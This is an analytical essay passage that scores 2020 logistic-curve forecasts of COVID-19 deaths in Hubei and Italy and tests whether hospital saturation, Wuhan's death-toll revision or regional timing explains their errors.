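| 25 February | 2,563 | 3,330 | +3% | +16% |
| 3 March | 2,835 | 3,150 | −2% | −19% |
| 10 March | 3,024 | 3,150 | −2% | −34% |

The method does better here than Vattay's own weak check would suggest. On 11 February, two thirds of the reported deaths were still to come, yet a line fitted to only seven growth rates, the same number as in the Italian fit, predicted the total to within 11%. The 95% range, about 2,300 to 4,200 deaths, includes the actual total.

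The fourth column improves steadily partly because, as an outbreak goes on, more of the deaths in the final total have already happened and don't need to be forecast. A forecaster who assumed on 10 March that nobody else would die would have been only 6% too low. The last column counts only the deaths that were still in the future, and the errors there don't shrink.

Weekly dates also don't show how much the forecast could change from day to day. It was 2,860 on 11 February, then fell to 1,900 on 12 February because the death total repeated the previous day's, a repeat that a forecaster could not yet correct. It rose to 3,590 on 13 February and 4,200 on 14 February.

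The end dates are steadier. In all five weekly fits, the day when 1.5% of deaths would be still to come fell between 15 and 19 March. But the count did not reach 98.5% of 3,222 until about 27 March, so all five dates were at least eight days early. Deaths tailed off more slowly than the logistic curve predicts, and fitting more data didn't correct this.

### The starting day was chosen with hindsight

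The forecasts in the table still use one piece of information from the future. Vattay chose 5 February as the start of the straight line from a plot of the whole outbreak. The forecast made on 11 February would have dropped to 2,480 if the line had started one day earlier, and risen to 3,620 if it had started two days later.

A fairer test would follow Vattay's rule for Italy, fitting the line from the day of the lockdown and forecasting eight days later. Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January, so the equivalent forecast for Hubei uses data up to 31 January. The growth rate had been falling, and the line fitted to it reaches zero at about 400 deaths. Hubei passed that figure on 3 February and eventually reported eight times as many deaths.

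Vattay's test could not reveal this failure, because it used a different starting rule from the Italian forecast.

### Levitt's forecasts in February 2020

Michael Levitt, a structural biologist at Stanford University and winner of the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, extrapolated Hubei's deaths while the outbreak was growing. He began following the Chinese figures in late January. He divided each day's death total by the previous day's and saw the daily increase fall from 30% on 29 January to 18% four days later.

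That is a drop of three percentage points a day. If the decline had continued at that rate, growth would have reached zero after six more days, on 8 February. Hubei had 350 deaths on 2 February, and daily increases of 15, 12, 9, 6 and 3% would have taken the total to about 540. The province passed that number on 5 February, the day Vattay's straight line begins. On 8 February, when the trend implied no new deaths, the total rose by 12%.

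Levitt plotted his line against time and Vattay plotted his against cumulative deaths, but both extrapolated by assuming that a short decline would continue at the same pace. Levitt later called this assumption naive.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2020), Levitt sent friends a report on 1 February predicting that growth in deaths would slow further over the next week and that daily deaths would soon begin to fall. About three weeks later, he predicted around 80,000 confirmed cases and 3,250 deaths for China as a whole, a forecast the newspaper described as "remarkably accurate". CGTN's *Nobel Laureate* (2020) reports that by 2 March he was forecasting 3,200 deaths in Hubei and fewer than 120 in the rest of China.

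These later numbers were accurate, and the Hubei figure was within 1% of the mid-April count. But Levitt made it with data up to 1 March, when 2,761 people had already died, or 86% of the eventual count. In late February the share was already close to three quarters. Even in early February, Levitt was right to expect growth to keep slowing, and only the straight line to zero was wrong. A rolling-origin record would show the early miss beside the late success, so a reader could see that the method failed at the difficult part of the forecast.

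### Wuhan adds 1,290 deaths

On 17 April 2020 Wuhan revised the death toll against which these forecasts would be scored. It added 1,290 deaths, for a total of 3,869, but only 325 confirmed cases, for a total of 50,333, according to People's Daily Online's *Wuhan revises figures of confirmed COVID-19 cases, deaths* (2020). The death toll had been 2,579, so it rose by 50%. Elegant (2020), in *Why Wuhan’s coronavirus death toll just jumped 50%*, attributed the increase to new counting methods and previously unreported deaths.

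Hubei's total rose from 3,222 to 4,512. The forecast of 3,158, which had seemed almost exactly right, was now 30% too low. The revision also made the 18 February forecast, previously among the less accurate, the closest of the weekly forecasts, with an error of −22%. The range calculated from the 11 February data no longer included the total.

A forecast based on official counts can only predict official counts, so it would be unfair to fault the method for failing to predict deaths that nobody had reported. The revision still matters, because whether Hubei's epidemic followed a logistic curve at all depends on when the people left out of the original count died.

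If officials had missed the same share of deaths throughout, multiplying every total by 1.4 would keep the line straight and raise the fitted final total to about 4,420. Dawn's *Wuhan raises virus death toll by 1,290* (2020) reports that state media attributed the undercount to overwhelmed medical facilities at the peak of the outbreak, and that an unnamed official said a few institutions had failed to link up with the disease control system in time early in the outbreak. These explanations make a constant share unlikely and suggest that the missing share was larger early on.

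Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 1,290 people had died before 5 February. Every later total then rises by 1,290, but each later day's count of new deaths is unchanged.

| Date | Growth rate, original count | Growth rate with 1,290 earlier deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | 12.3% | 3.7% |
| 11 February | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| 15 February | 9.0% | 5.0% |
| 18 February | 5.9% | 3.5% |
| 25 February | 2.8% | 1.8% |

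The growth rate now rises for ten days before it falls, and the straight line from 5 February disappears. The truth probably lies between these two cases. Without a date for each added death, the Hubei fit can't distinguish a logistic epidemic from one that looked logistic because hospitals reported badly at first.

### From Hubei to Italy

A finished outbreak is a tempting guide to a new one, because a week of data from the new one provides so little information. Bartolomeo and colleagues calibrated a forecast for Italy on Hubei's data. Vattay fitted Italy's data separately but treated Italy's similarity to Hubei as support for the Italian forecast.

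The growth rate fell by 4.6 percentage points per 1,000 deaths in Hubei and by 4.05 in Italy, so the two slopes were the same within the fitting error. Vattay suggested that this might be a universal consequence of lockdown, but a slope measured per death depends on the size of the outbreak. If two provinces each followed Hubei's curve, their combined growth rate would equal Hubei's on every day, but their combined deaths would be twice as high. The slope would therefore be half as steep, even though the disease and the lockdown were the same. A universal effect of lockdown would have to appear in a quantity that doesn't depend on where the forecaster draws the border. The Italian slope was also so uncertain that it would have matched many other outbreaks.

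In April, Vattay fitted the SIR equation to data up to the 13th and found quite different parameters for the two places. The last two rows of the table follow from the others.

| | Hubei | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate (β), per day | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| Removal rate (γ), per day | 0.177 | 0.057 |
| Average infectious period (1/γ) | 6 days | 17 days |
| Basic reproduction number (R0) | 2.1 | 4.7 |
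| Initial growth (β − γ), per day | 19% | 21% |
| Time for daily deaths to halve near the end | 6 days | 13 days |

Vattay's explanation is that the two lockdowns worked differently. In China, people who tested positive or developed symptoms went straight to quarantine facilities, so they could infect others for only about six days. Infected Italians stayed in contact with their households for the whole course of the disease.

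These estimates deserve some caution because they assume that the SIR model is right, and because Vattay's data for Hubei end four days before Wuhan's revision. The infectious period there could also be anywhere from about five to seven days within one standard error, though that is still far from 17 days.

If the estimates are roughly right, the similarity that Vattay saw in March was a poor guide. The initial growth rate is the difference between β and γ, so an epidemic with more transmission and faster isolation can start almost the same way as one with less transmission and slower isolation. They diverge later, because the decline depends mostly on how long people remain infectious. With these parameters, daily deaths would take twice as long to halve in Italy as in Hubei, and a forecaster who assumed Hubei's pace of decline would predict too early an end even with the right death toll.

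## The Italian forecast of March 2020 and a change in deaths per infection

Italy's death toll passed Vattay's forecast of 5,996 on 23 March, four days after the date on the paper. ANSA reported 601 new deaths that evening, although according to Vattay's line, growth should have stopped by then.

The growth rates had begun to deviate from the line around 17 March. The table compares them with that line and a second one that Vattay fitted later in March.

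| Date (March 2020) | New deaths | Cumulative deaths (N) | Two-day growth rate | First line | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 475 | 2,978 | 13.8% | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| 19 | 427 | 3,405 | 13.2% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| 20 | 627 | 4,032 | 13.1% | 8.0% | 12.6% |
| 21 | 793 | 4,825 | 14.7% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| 22 | 651 | 5,476 | 13.2% | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| 23 | 601 | 6,077 | 10.3% | below zero | 10.9% |
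| 24 | 743 | 6,820 | 9.9% | below zero | 10.3% |
| 25 | 683 | 7,503 | 9.5% | below zero | 9.8% |

The total for 21 March comes from Medical Xpress' *Italy's daily virus deaths climb to nearly 800* (2020), and those for 18, 22, 23 and 25 March come from ANSA. The rest follow by subtraction. The growth rate stayed between 13 and 15% for five days, while the first line fell almost to zero. The growth rate then fell again, but much more slowly than before.

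### Three more forecasts

Vattay revised the paper within two weeks. The new version treats 17 March as a structural break and fits a second line to the points after it. This line falls by 0.8 percentage points per 1,000 deaths, a fifth of the original slope, and reaches zero at 19,557 deaths, plus or minus 1,670. The revision moves the forecast end of the epidemic from mid-April to 8 May.

The second line matched the data well in late March but failed in April. *PANDEMIA COVID‐19 ‐ BOLLETTINO DEL 9 Aprile 2020 (giorno #48)* (Manca, 2020) gives 18,279 deaths for 9 April, 610 of them new. That is a growth rate of 3.3%, compared with 1.0% on the line. Italy passed 19,557 deaths around 12 April. *L'andamento dell'epidemia COVID-19 in ITALIA* (Buzzetti, 2021) shows in its weekly figures that about 200 people a day were still dying from 7 to 13 May, when the epidemic should have been over.

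*Analysis of the evolution of the Sars-Cov-2 in Italy* (2020) made the same error as Vattay. It fitted a logistic curve to official data up to 27 March and forecast about 17,800 deaths, but Italy passed that total on 9 April.

The two estimates in Vattay's April paper, from data up to 13 April, were much higher: about 30,000 deaths from the full SIR equation and 34,335 from a simplified version for the period after the peak. By then, in the fitted model, few of the people within the disease's reach are still susceptible, so Vattay drops the exponential term from the equation. What remains is

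dN/dt = γ(ND − N)

This is also a straight line, but it shows new deaths against cumulative deaths, whereas the March lines showed the growth rate. It reaches zero when cumulative deaths equal ND, the number of people who would die if everyone within reach caught the disease. Vattay's fit gave γ as 0.036 per day.

Scoring the four forecasts requires choosing an end date for the first wave. The Italian Ministry of Health's *Covid-19, situation report update at 25 June 2020 18.00* (2020) gives 34,678 deaths. Blitz Quotidiano's *Coronavirus, il bollettino di lunedì 29 giugno* gives a total of 34,744 four days later, with six new deaths, the fewest since 28 February. The errors below are relative to 34,744.

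| Forecast | Made in | Final total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line | mid-March | 5,996 | −83% |
| Second line | late March | 19,557 ± 1,670 | −44% |
| SIR equation | mid-April | about 30,000 | −14% |
| Post-peak line | mid-April | 34,335 ± 2,331 | −1% |

All four were too low. The published error on the second forecast was also far too small, since the outcome was nine standard errors above the predicted value.

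The April forecasts had an easier task, because about 20,500 people had already died by 13 April. Of the 14,200 or so deaths still to come, the SIR equation missed a third. The post-peak line missed only 3%, which is a very good result, though the daily deaths it implied were somewhat wrong. At a total of 24,648 deaths, the line implied about 350 new deaths a day, but Manca's bulletin for 21 April (2020), when Italy reached that total, gives 534. Daily deaths stayed above the line for weeks. Italy passed 34,335 deaths in mid-June, when the forecast would still have been about 1,500 short of that total.

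None of these totals was the "ultimate outcome" that the first paper's title promised. Deaths stayed low through the summer, with 33 in the week from 13 to 19 August, but by the end of November 5,000 people a week were dying in a second wave. Buzzetti counts 127,566 deaths by 30 June 2021, almost four times the first-wave toll. A government that took the word "ultimate" literally would have been badly misled. I don't think the curves were at fault, because they described an epidemic under lockdown, and Italy had lifted the lockdown long before the second wave.

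### Vattay's explanation

In the revised March paper, Vattay attributed the break to health-system saturation. He argued that Italian hospitals had reached capacity on 17 March and could no longer treat everyone properly, which raised the infection fatality ratio. Infections that would have led to about 3,500 further deaths would now lead to about 17,000.

The effect of such a rise is easy to calculate. Suppose that the ratio changes from f1 to f2 when deaths stand at Nb, and that infections carry on exactly as before. The deaths up to Nb have already happened and don't change. At the old ratio there would have been N∞ − Nb more. Each of those becomes f2/f1 deaths, so

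new total = Nb + (f2/f1)(N∞ − Nb)

Deaths per day also rise by a factor of f2/f1, starting at the break. The cumulative total is still Nb at that moment, so the growth rate rises by the same factor.

With Vattay's first line, Nb is 2,503 and N∞ − Nb is 3,493. Rearranging the formula gives the rise needed to reach any particular total. For Vattay's second forecast it is

f2/f1 = (19,557 − 2,503) / 3,493 = 4.9

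The table shows the effects of rises of different sizes. Its last column extends the first line by one day and multiplies the new deaths by f2/f1.

| Rise in the fatality ratio (f2/f1) | Final total | Growth rate just after the break | New deaths on 18 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 | 14% | 360 |
| 2-fold | 9,500 | 28% | 730 |
| 4.9-fold | 19,557 | 69% | 1,770 |
| 9.2-fold | 34,700 | 130% | 3,350 |

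Doubling the fatality ratio would account for only about 3,500 of the 28,700 deaths that the first forecast missed. To explain all the first-wave deaths, the ratio would have had to rise more than ninefold. If it started at 0.5 to 1%, the range WHO gives, that would mean 5 to 9% of everyone infected died.

### The missing jump

A 4.9-fold rise on 17 March would have been obvious in the next evening's bulletin, which would have reported about 1,770 deaths. The published growth rate would have been 41%. (This is lower than the 69% in the table because the bulletin's total already includes that day's extra deaths.) The actual figures were 475 deaths and 16%. Italy never reported much more than half of 1,770 deaths in a day during the first wave.

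Even a doubling would have produced about 1,450 deaths over 18 and 19 March, but Italy reported 902. That is 24% more than the first line implied, so a small immediate rise is possible, although late reporting could also produce a difference of that size.

Vattay's two lines show the same problem. At 2,503 deaths, the first line gives a growth rate of 14.1% and the second gives 13.8%, and the lines cross at about 2,600 deaths. The slope of the growth rate therefore changed at the break, but the rate itself did not jump. A sudden rise in the fatality ratio should raise the growth rate at once, after which the rate should fall steeply as the old infections run out.

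The end date is a further difficulty. If infections followed their old course, deaths after the break would be a fixed multiple of those on the old curve, and would die away at the same pace. Near the end of that curve daily deaths shrink by a factor of e^(−λ0) each day. The time they need to fall to any given low number therefore lengthens by

ln(f2/f1) / λ0 = ln 4.9 / 0.243 = 6.5 days

If the end is instead the day when a fixed share of the final total remains, the delay is less than two days, because the final total has grown as well. Vattay's forecast end moved by more than three weeks. A higher fatality ratio can't explain a delay that long, so infections must have continued for longer than the first line assumed.

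### Could the ratio have risen gradually?

Hospitals fill up gradually, and patients usually die some time after their care gets worse. In Istituto Superiore di Sanità's *Report sulle caratteristiche dei pazienti deceduti positivi a COVID-19 in Italia* (2020), the median time from first symptoms to death was eight days. If saturation mainly harmed people who fell ill after 17 March, its effect on the death count would have built up over a week or two. This gradual effect would remove the jump, so the idea is worth testing properly.

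Suppose the ratio climbs in equal daily steps for ten days, from its old level on 17 March to a new one on 27 March, and then stays there. The new level has to be higher than if the ratio had jumped all at once, because many of the old infections end in death or recovery before the ratio has finished rising. Reaching 19,557 deaths requires a new level 7.7 times the old one.

Spreading out the rise this way makes the first day more plausible, with about 600 deaths on 18 March instead of 1,770, but it makes the rest of the curve worse. Daily deaths climb to a peak of about 1,370 on 24 March, when Italy reported 743, and then fall to about 90 by 9 April, when the actual figure was 610.

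Assuming that deaths per infection rose along a different path doesn't help. Whatever the path, dividing the reported deaths on each day by the deaths on the old curve gives the factor by which deaths per infection must have risen by that day for the explanation to hold.

| Date | Daily deaths on the first line | Reported deaths | Rise in the fatality ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | 363 | 475 | 1.3-fold |
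| 21 March | 330 | 793 | 2.4-fold |
| 25 March | 211 | 683 | 3.2-fold |
| 9 April | 11 | 610 | 54-fold |
| 17 April | 2 | 575 | about 290-fold |
| 21 April | 0.8 | 534 | more than 600-fold |

The numbers up to 25 March look like those of a health system under growing strain, and a forecaster at the time could reasonably have believed in a threefold rise in deaths per infection. If that ratio started in WHO's range, it would have to reach between 27 and 54% by 9 April. The 575 deaths in Manca's bulletin for 17 April 2020 would require it to exceed 100%, meaning that more people had died than had caught the disease.

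The only way around this that I can see is to suppose that patients also took longer to die. The people who died in late April would then be ones who, at the old pace, would have died in March. Delays postpone deaths without adding any, so this explanation still needs the full 9.2-fold rise to reach the first-wave toll. It also needs many patients to survive several weeks longer than before. Overcrowded hospitals would more likely shorten survival, and the median time from symptoms to death rose by only two days between the health institute's reports of 20 March and 2 April.

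So a change in the fatality ratio can't by itself explain the gap between the first forecast and the actual outcome, though it may have contributed. Worse care could account for some of the deaths above the first line in late March, and unforeseen infections for the rest. The death count can't separate the two effects, because it gives only the product of infections and the fatality ratio.

Vattay's April paper drops the explanation and doesn't mention hospital capacity. It assumes a fixed ratio between deaths and removed people, and fits one smooth curve to the Italian data from before and after 17 March. On that view, the apparent break was curvature that the first fit had missed.

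### Which changes in the fatality ratio matter

This explanation fails, but a change in the fatality ratio could still distort the forecast. A ratio that is constant from the start doesn't affect the forecast end date, because it cancels out of the growth rate. If the Italian ratio had been twice as high throughout, the count on 17 March would have been 5,006 and the line would have reached zero at 11,992, but λ0 and the end date would have been the same.

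A change partway through does cause an error, and the formula gives its size:

error = (f2/f1 − 1)(N∞ − Nb)

The second factor is the number of deaths still to come at the old ratio, so the same change causes a larger error early in the epidemic than late. On 17 March, 58% of the forecast deaths were still to come, so a doubling of the ratio would have raised the total by 58%. If the ratio had doubled when only 10% remained, the total would have risen by 10%.

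Improvements in care also make the forecast wrong. If doctors had learned to halve the risk of death from 17 March on, the final total would have been about 4,250, and a forecast of 5,996 would have been 41% too high. With the 62% reduction that Poletti and colleagues estimated for Lombardy from mid-March, the total would have been about 3,800. That change is in the opposite direction from the one in Vattay's explanation. Fewer deaths than forecast would be welcome, but a forecaster who mistook the falling growth rate of deaths for a fall in infections might advise lifting a lockdown too soon.

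A slow drift in the fatality ratio is harder to notice than a sudden change. Daily deaths are the fatality ratio times the number of infections that reach their outcome that day, so the growth rate of daily deaths is roughly the sum of the growth rates of those two factors. If the number of infections reaching their outcome each day is steady and the ratio falls by 3% a day, daily deaths also fall by 3% a day and halve in 23 days. The points on the forecaster's plot then slope down towards a final total, with no jump or obvious kink, although the epidemic isn't ending.

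## Was hospital saturation the cause of the Italian break?

Vattay's date for saturation, 17 March, was about right. Lombardy had about 720 intensive-care beds before the epidemic. Molinari, Pistoia and Antonelli (2020) note in *SARS-CoV-2* that patients filled 85 to 90% of them in a normal winter, which left roughly 70 to 110 free. Trentini, Marziano and colleagues (2021) found in *The pressure on healthcare system and intensive care utilization* that COVID-19 patients alone outnumbered the 720 beds from 14 March to 25 April.

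But the limit kept rising as hospitals added beds. *Use of critical care resources during the first 2 weeks* reports that Lombardy, Veneto and Emilia-Romagna expanded from 1,545 beds to 1,989 between 24 February and 8 March and avoided rationing. They also gave breathing support to 260 patients outside intensive care, up from four. By 3 April Lombardy had 1,761 beds, and COVID-19 patients occupied 1,381 of them.

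Hospitals were strained at about the right time to explain the break, but the strain would have had to raise deaths per infection 4.9-fold to produce Vattay's second forecast.

### Hospital deaths in the worst weeks

Trentini and colleagues followed 43,538 COVID-19 patients in Lombardy and grouped them by the date they entered hospital. The percentages below come from the study's patient counts.

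| Entered hospital | Patients | Reached intensive care | Over-69s who reached intensive care | Died, all patients | Died, intensive-care patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 13 March | 10,841 | 13% | 8% | 32% | 52% |
| 14 March to 25 April | 29,288 | 8% | 4% | 27% | 44% |
| 26 April to 12 July | 3,409 | 3% | 3% | 13% | 28% |

The third and fourth columns show what looks like rationing. After adjustment for sex, other illnesses and province, the odds of a patient aged 70 or over being admitted to intensive care fell by more than half in the worst period (odds ratio 0.47), and those who did get a bed waited 82% longer. Patients under 56 lost less access, but their odds of dying in intensive care rose by 43%, though the confidence interval's lower bound was no change. Trentini and colleagues suggest that doctors kept scarce beds for those most likely to survive, as Italian ethics guidance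 had recommended.

Yet the share of hospital patients who died went down. The age mix doesn't explain this, since people over 69 made up 48% of patients in the first period and 47% in the second. And because 32% of patients were already dying before 14 March, their death rate could not have risen 4.9-fold. Even if every later patient had died, it would only have tripled.

A patient who entered hospital on 10 March and died on 20 March belongs to the first group, although the bed shortage may have contributed to the death. Monthly figures partly answer this objection. *The First 110,593 COVID-19 Patients Hospitalised in Lombardy* (Mauer, Chiecca and colleagues, 2022) reports that 39.8% of patients admitted in February died, compared with 30% in March and 23.9% in April. The February patients had the highest death rate although they arrived at least two weeks before the 720 beds ran out. They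 were also older (63% were 70 or over, compared with 49% in March), which accounts for some of the difference.

Crowding could have raised the death rate even as the overall rate fell, because doctors were learning to treat a new disease while their wards filled up. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare patients who faced different amounts of crowding at about the same time.

### How much harm crowding does

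Soria, Galimberti and colleagues (2021), in *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, made this comparison at a hospital in Monza, near Milan, where 283 of 1,225 patients died. After adjustment for age and sex, a patient's daily risk of dying was 11% higher for every 50 additional COVID-19 patients in the hospital, which compounds to a 2.6-fold rise from zero patients to the peak of 465. The estimate for a second, smaller hospital was steeper, at 35% per 50 patients, but that hospital peaked at 178 patients, so the rise from zero to the peak was about threefold. Neither analysis could adjust for how ill patients were when they arrived.

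The largest study, *Association between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals* (Kadri, Sun and colleagues, 2021), covered 144,116 patients from March to August 2020. It ranked each hospital in each month by its COVID-19 caseload, weighted for severity, relative to its normal number of beds. Compared with the less crowded half, the odds of death were 11% higher just above the middle of the ranking, 42% higher between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and double in the top 1%. (Doubling the odds less than doubles the risk, so a 15% risk of death becomes 26%.) The top 1% treated 19% of all the patients, according to CIDRAP's *COVID-19 surges at US hospitals may have led to 6,000 deaths*.

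Kadri and colleagues attribute 23% of the deaths to crowding, or 5,868 deaths (range 3,584 to 8,171). By that estimate, total deaths were 1.3 times what they would have been without crowding. Survival improved over time at every level of crowding, as it did in Lombardy, but it remained lower in the crowded hospitals. CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths* reports that even in the Delta wave of late 2021, when doctors knew the disease, crowding contributed to about one in five COVID-19 deaths at 620 American hospitals.

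Ciminelli and Garcia-Mandico (2020), in *How Emergency Care Congestion Increases Covid-19 Mortality*, measured access to intensive care in Lombardy by driving time to the nearest unit. At the peak, mortality was about 60% higher in a municipality 15 minutes from a unit than in one that had its own, and the gap closed as emergency calls returned to normal. They estimate that Lombardy's toll of just over 26,000 would have been just under 20,500 if every municipality had had a unit. They describe the difference as 25 to 28% of deaths, but those totals imply about 22%. The whole effect came from the mountainous Alps subregion, where emergency calls for breathing problems rose more than eightfold. Elsewhere, distance made no statistically significant difference. The method can't detect harm that fell equally on towns near hospitals and towns far from them, so 22% could be too low.

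A comparison of two waves at one hospital in Pavia, south of Milan, gives a rough upper limit on how much crowding raised the death rate. In *The potential role of ICU capacity strain in COVID-19 mortality*, Mojoli, Cutti and colleagues (2021) found that 33.3% of ward patients died in the first wave and 19.6% in the second. Patients who needed intensive care reached it after an average of 90 hours in the first wave and 57 hours in the second. But all second-wave patients also received steroids as appropriate, so crowding can explain only part of the 1.7-fold difference in death rates.

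The best case for saturation comes from a simulation. *Why is COVID-19 Mortality in Lombardy so High?* (Favero, 2020) added a limit on intensive-care beds to a standard epidemic model and assumed that any patient who needed a bed and couldn't get one died. The simulated daily deaths match Lombardy's with the limit and look like those of neighbouring Veneto without it. The match is impressive, but the assumption that everyone turned away dies builds much of the result into the model. Favero's inputs also limit how far saturation could raise the fatality ratio. They make 1.38% of infections fatal whatever the care, and another 10% severe, of which a fifth need intensive care. With no intensive-care beds at all, Lombardy's fatality ratio would have reached about 3.4%, or 2.4 times its normal level.

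The table applies these figures to Vattay's first forecast, as if the whole rise had come on 17 March.

| Evidence | Comparison | Rise in deaths or risk | First forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadri and colleagues | US deaths with and without crowding | 1.3-fold | 7,000 |
| Ciminelli and Garcia-Mandico | Lombardy with and without nearby units | 1.3-fold | 7,000 |
| Mojoli and colleagues | Pavia wards, first and second waves | 1.7-fold | 8,400 |
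| Favero's inputs | No intensive-care beds at all | 2.4-fold | 10,900 |
| Soria and colleagues | Monza at its fullest and empty | 2.6-fold | 11,600 |
| Vattay | Needed for the second forecast | 4.9-fold | 19,600 |

Even the extreme cases, which no region as a whole experienced, give about half the rise that Vattay's explanation needs.

### Deaths at home and in care homes

Hospital records miss people who never reached a hospital, and Lombardy had a great many of them. The usual way to count them is through excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected from earlier years. Mauer and colleagues cite an estimate of 25,782 excess deaths in Lombardy between 15 February and 15 May 2020. Soria and colleagues note that the official COVID-19 toll on 14 May was 15,296, which leaves out about 41% of the excess. (The headline of Medical Xpress' *Four in ten extra deaths in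 Lombardy not linked to COVID-19* (2020) gives the same proportion.) Among Trentini and colleagues' patients there were 11,906 deaths, fewer than half of the excess.

These people may have died of COVID-19 even though they were never diagnosed with it. *Robustly estimating the COVID19 epidemic curve in northern Italy using all-cause mortality* (Presotto, 2020) reports that even people with severe symptoms went untested at the peak, and that the province of Bergamo had 6,100 extra deaths but attributed only 2,500 to the virus. *Older People Living in Long-Term Care Facilities and Mortality Rates* reports that deaths in Milan's care homes in March and April were four times those of previous years.

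Some of these people probably died because the health system had no room for them. Ciminelli and Garcia-Mandico cite a report of ambulances taking an hour for trips that used to take eight minutes. But care-home outbreaks can raise deaths per infection without a shortage of beds, because they shift infections towards the people most likely to die. Presotto's estimates fit such a shift. In the Milan area, the reproduction number in the two weeks from 7 March was 0.96 for people over 75 and 0.73 for those aged 65 to 75.

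But the uncounted deaths can't explain the break, because they were never in the series that Vattay fitted. If saturation moved deaths out of hospitals and out of the official count, it lowered the official growth rate. The relevant deaths are the ones in Lombardy that officials counted but that are not in Trentini and colleagues' records, about 3,400 in all. If saturation had caused all of them, it would have raised the region's official toll by 28%.

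Poletti and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the contacts of known cases and recording who died, in hospital or elsewhere. Among infected contacts aged 80 or over, 21 of 69 died in the clusters found before 16 March and 7 of 86 in those found later. People in the last of the early clusters would have fallen ill just as beds ran out, so hospital strain may have contributed to the first figure. Still, if deaths per infection had risen fivefold after 17 March, a much larger share of infected contacts should have died in the later clusters than in the early ones, but the share was smaller.

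### Confirmed cases left their curve too

Hospital saturation can raise deaths per infection, but it can't make more people test positive, and Italian case counts also departed from their forecast. *On the Evolution of Covid-19 in Italy* (Dattoli, Di Palma and colleagues, 2020) fitted a logistic curve to infections up to 16 March. The curve put the peak of new infections at around 17 March and levelled off at about 50,000 infections. The figures published on 20 March no longer fitted that forecast, only days after deaths left Vattay's line. Wider testing can also raise case counts, so this isn't conclusive, but it points to infections as the main cause.

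Dattoli and colleagues attribute the break to geography. Early national figures mostly reflected Lombardy, but by about 20 March cases in the rest of Italy were overtaking those in Lombardy. The researchers replaced the single logistic curve with the sum of two.

*Time, Space and Social Interactions* (Scala, Flori and colleagues, 2020) measured how many days each region's epidemic ran behind Lombardy's. Emilia-Romagna was 3.1 days behind, Piedmont 9.0, Tuscany 10.4, Lazio 14.5 and Basilicata, the last region, 19.2. So few people travelled between regions that each epidemic, once started, developed almost independently.

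Adding together regional epidemics that started at different times bends the forecaster's line. Suppose Italy had consisted of two equal regions, each following Vattay's first line exactly to about 6,000 deaths, with the second ten days behind the first. A line drawn through the combined growth rates on days 0 and 8 reaches zero at 7,600 deaths. A line drawn through days 8 and 16 reaches zero at 10,200, still short of the true total of 12,000. The forecast keeps rising even though both regions follow logistic curves exactly and the fatality ratio never changes.

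But geography can't explain the whole error. Lombardy alone had 15,296 official deaths by mid-May, two and a half times what Vattay had forecast for the entire country. Logistic fits also failed within single regions. *Analysis of the evolution of the Sars-Cov-2 in Italy* raised its forecast for Lombardy by 20% between 25 March and 1 April, to 11,190 deaths, which was still too low. *On the uncertainty of real-time predictions of epidemic growths* (2020) also found that fits for northern regions predicted the next few days poorly. Each region is a sum of provinces, so its curve may bend in the same way to some extent, but a larger error had another cause.

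### The lockdown came too late to shape the first line

Vattay attributed the fall in the growth rate after 9 March to the lockdown. Presotto's figures for the delay from infection to death can be used to test this. They give an average delay of 21 days and imply that fewer than 2% of fatal infections end in death within eight days.

The lockdown can't have caused the drop in the growth rate from 22.0% on 11 March to 14.7% on 14 March, the days that gave the line nearly all of its slope. Even if the lockdown had prevented every infection in Italy after 9 March, daily deaths would have been only about 1% lower on 14 March than without it, and about 12% lower on 17 March, assuming infections had been doubling every three days until then. Reporting delays would have made the difference even smaller.

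An earlier slowdown in transmission may have caused the break. Presotto estimates that the reproduction number in Bergamo and Brescia, two of the first provinces hit, was about 2.6 until 23 February. Over the next two weeks, with schools closed and people aware of the virus, it was between about 1.1 and 1.5. These estimates come from deaths, and Presotto fixed the dates of the changes in advance, so they can't prove when transmission fell. But Riccardo and colleagues also found transmission in Lombardy falling from 24 February. Because deaths trail infections by only about two weeks in a fast-growing outbreak, a slowdown in late February would start to show in deaths around 8 March.

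The first line therefore reflected a one-off drop from very fast to slower growth, mixed with reporting noise, and extended that drop as if it would continue to zero. An epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.3 is still growing. The lockdown brought the number below one in most of the places Presotto studied, and its effect should have become visible in deaths from about 21 March. The national growth rate did begin to fall more steadily at about that point, from 13.2% on 22 March to 9.5% on 25 March.

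### How much a smooth bend explains

The table sets the reported growth rates beside those on the single smooth SIR curve that Vattay fitted in April.

| Date (March 2020) | Cumulative deaths (N) | Reported two-day growth rate | Vattay's April curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 827 | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| 14 | 1,441 | 14.7% | 18.4% |
| 17 | 2,503 | 13.9% | 16.5% |
| 21 | 4,825 | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 25 | 7,503 | 9.5% | 10.1% |

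The reported rates fall on both sides of the curve and show no unusual change on 17 March. This agreement is weak evidence for the curve, because Vattay fitted it to these same deaths. Between 11 and 17 March, the curve falls by three percentage points and the reported rate by eight. A bend therefore explains why the later slope was gentle, but not why the early slope was so steep. Even a line that follows this curve from its start reaches zero at 10,100 deaths, well above 5,996. The rest of the steepness came from scatter in seven data points, including an unusually low count on Saturday 14 March.

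The cause of the bend is also unclear. In Bergamo, susceptible people may have been running out. Presotto found that the reproduction number fell further there under lockdown than in regions with the same rules, and inferred that 43% of the province had already been infected by mid-March. Nationally the figure was a few percent, so the bend in the national data must have another cause, such as regional delays or staged restrictions.

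### Dividing up the missing deaths

Hospital saturation probably killed thousands of Italians, but it wasn't the main reason the forecast failed. If it caused 23% of the roughly 32,200 official deaths after 17 March, the share that Kadri and colleagues found in the United States, it killed about 7,400 people. Without those deaths, the first wave would still have killed about 27,000, four and a half times the forecast. The same effect adds only 1,000 deaths if it is applied just to the infections that the first line implied. That figure is much smaller because most of the deaths came from infections beyond those the line implied.

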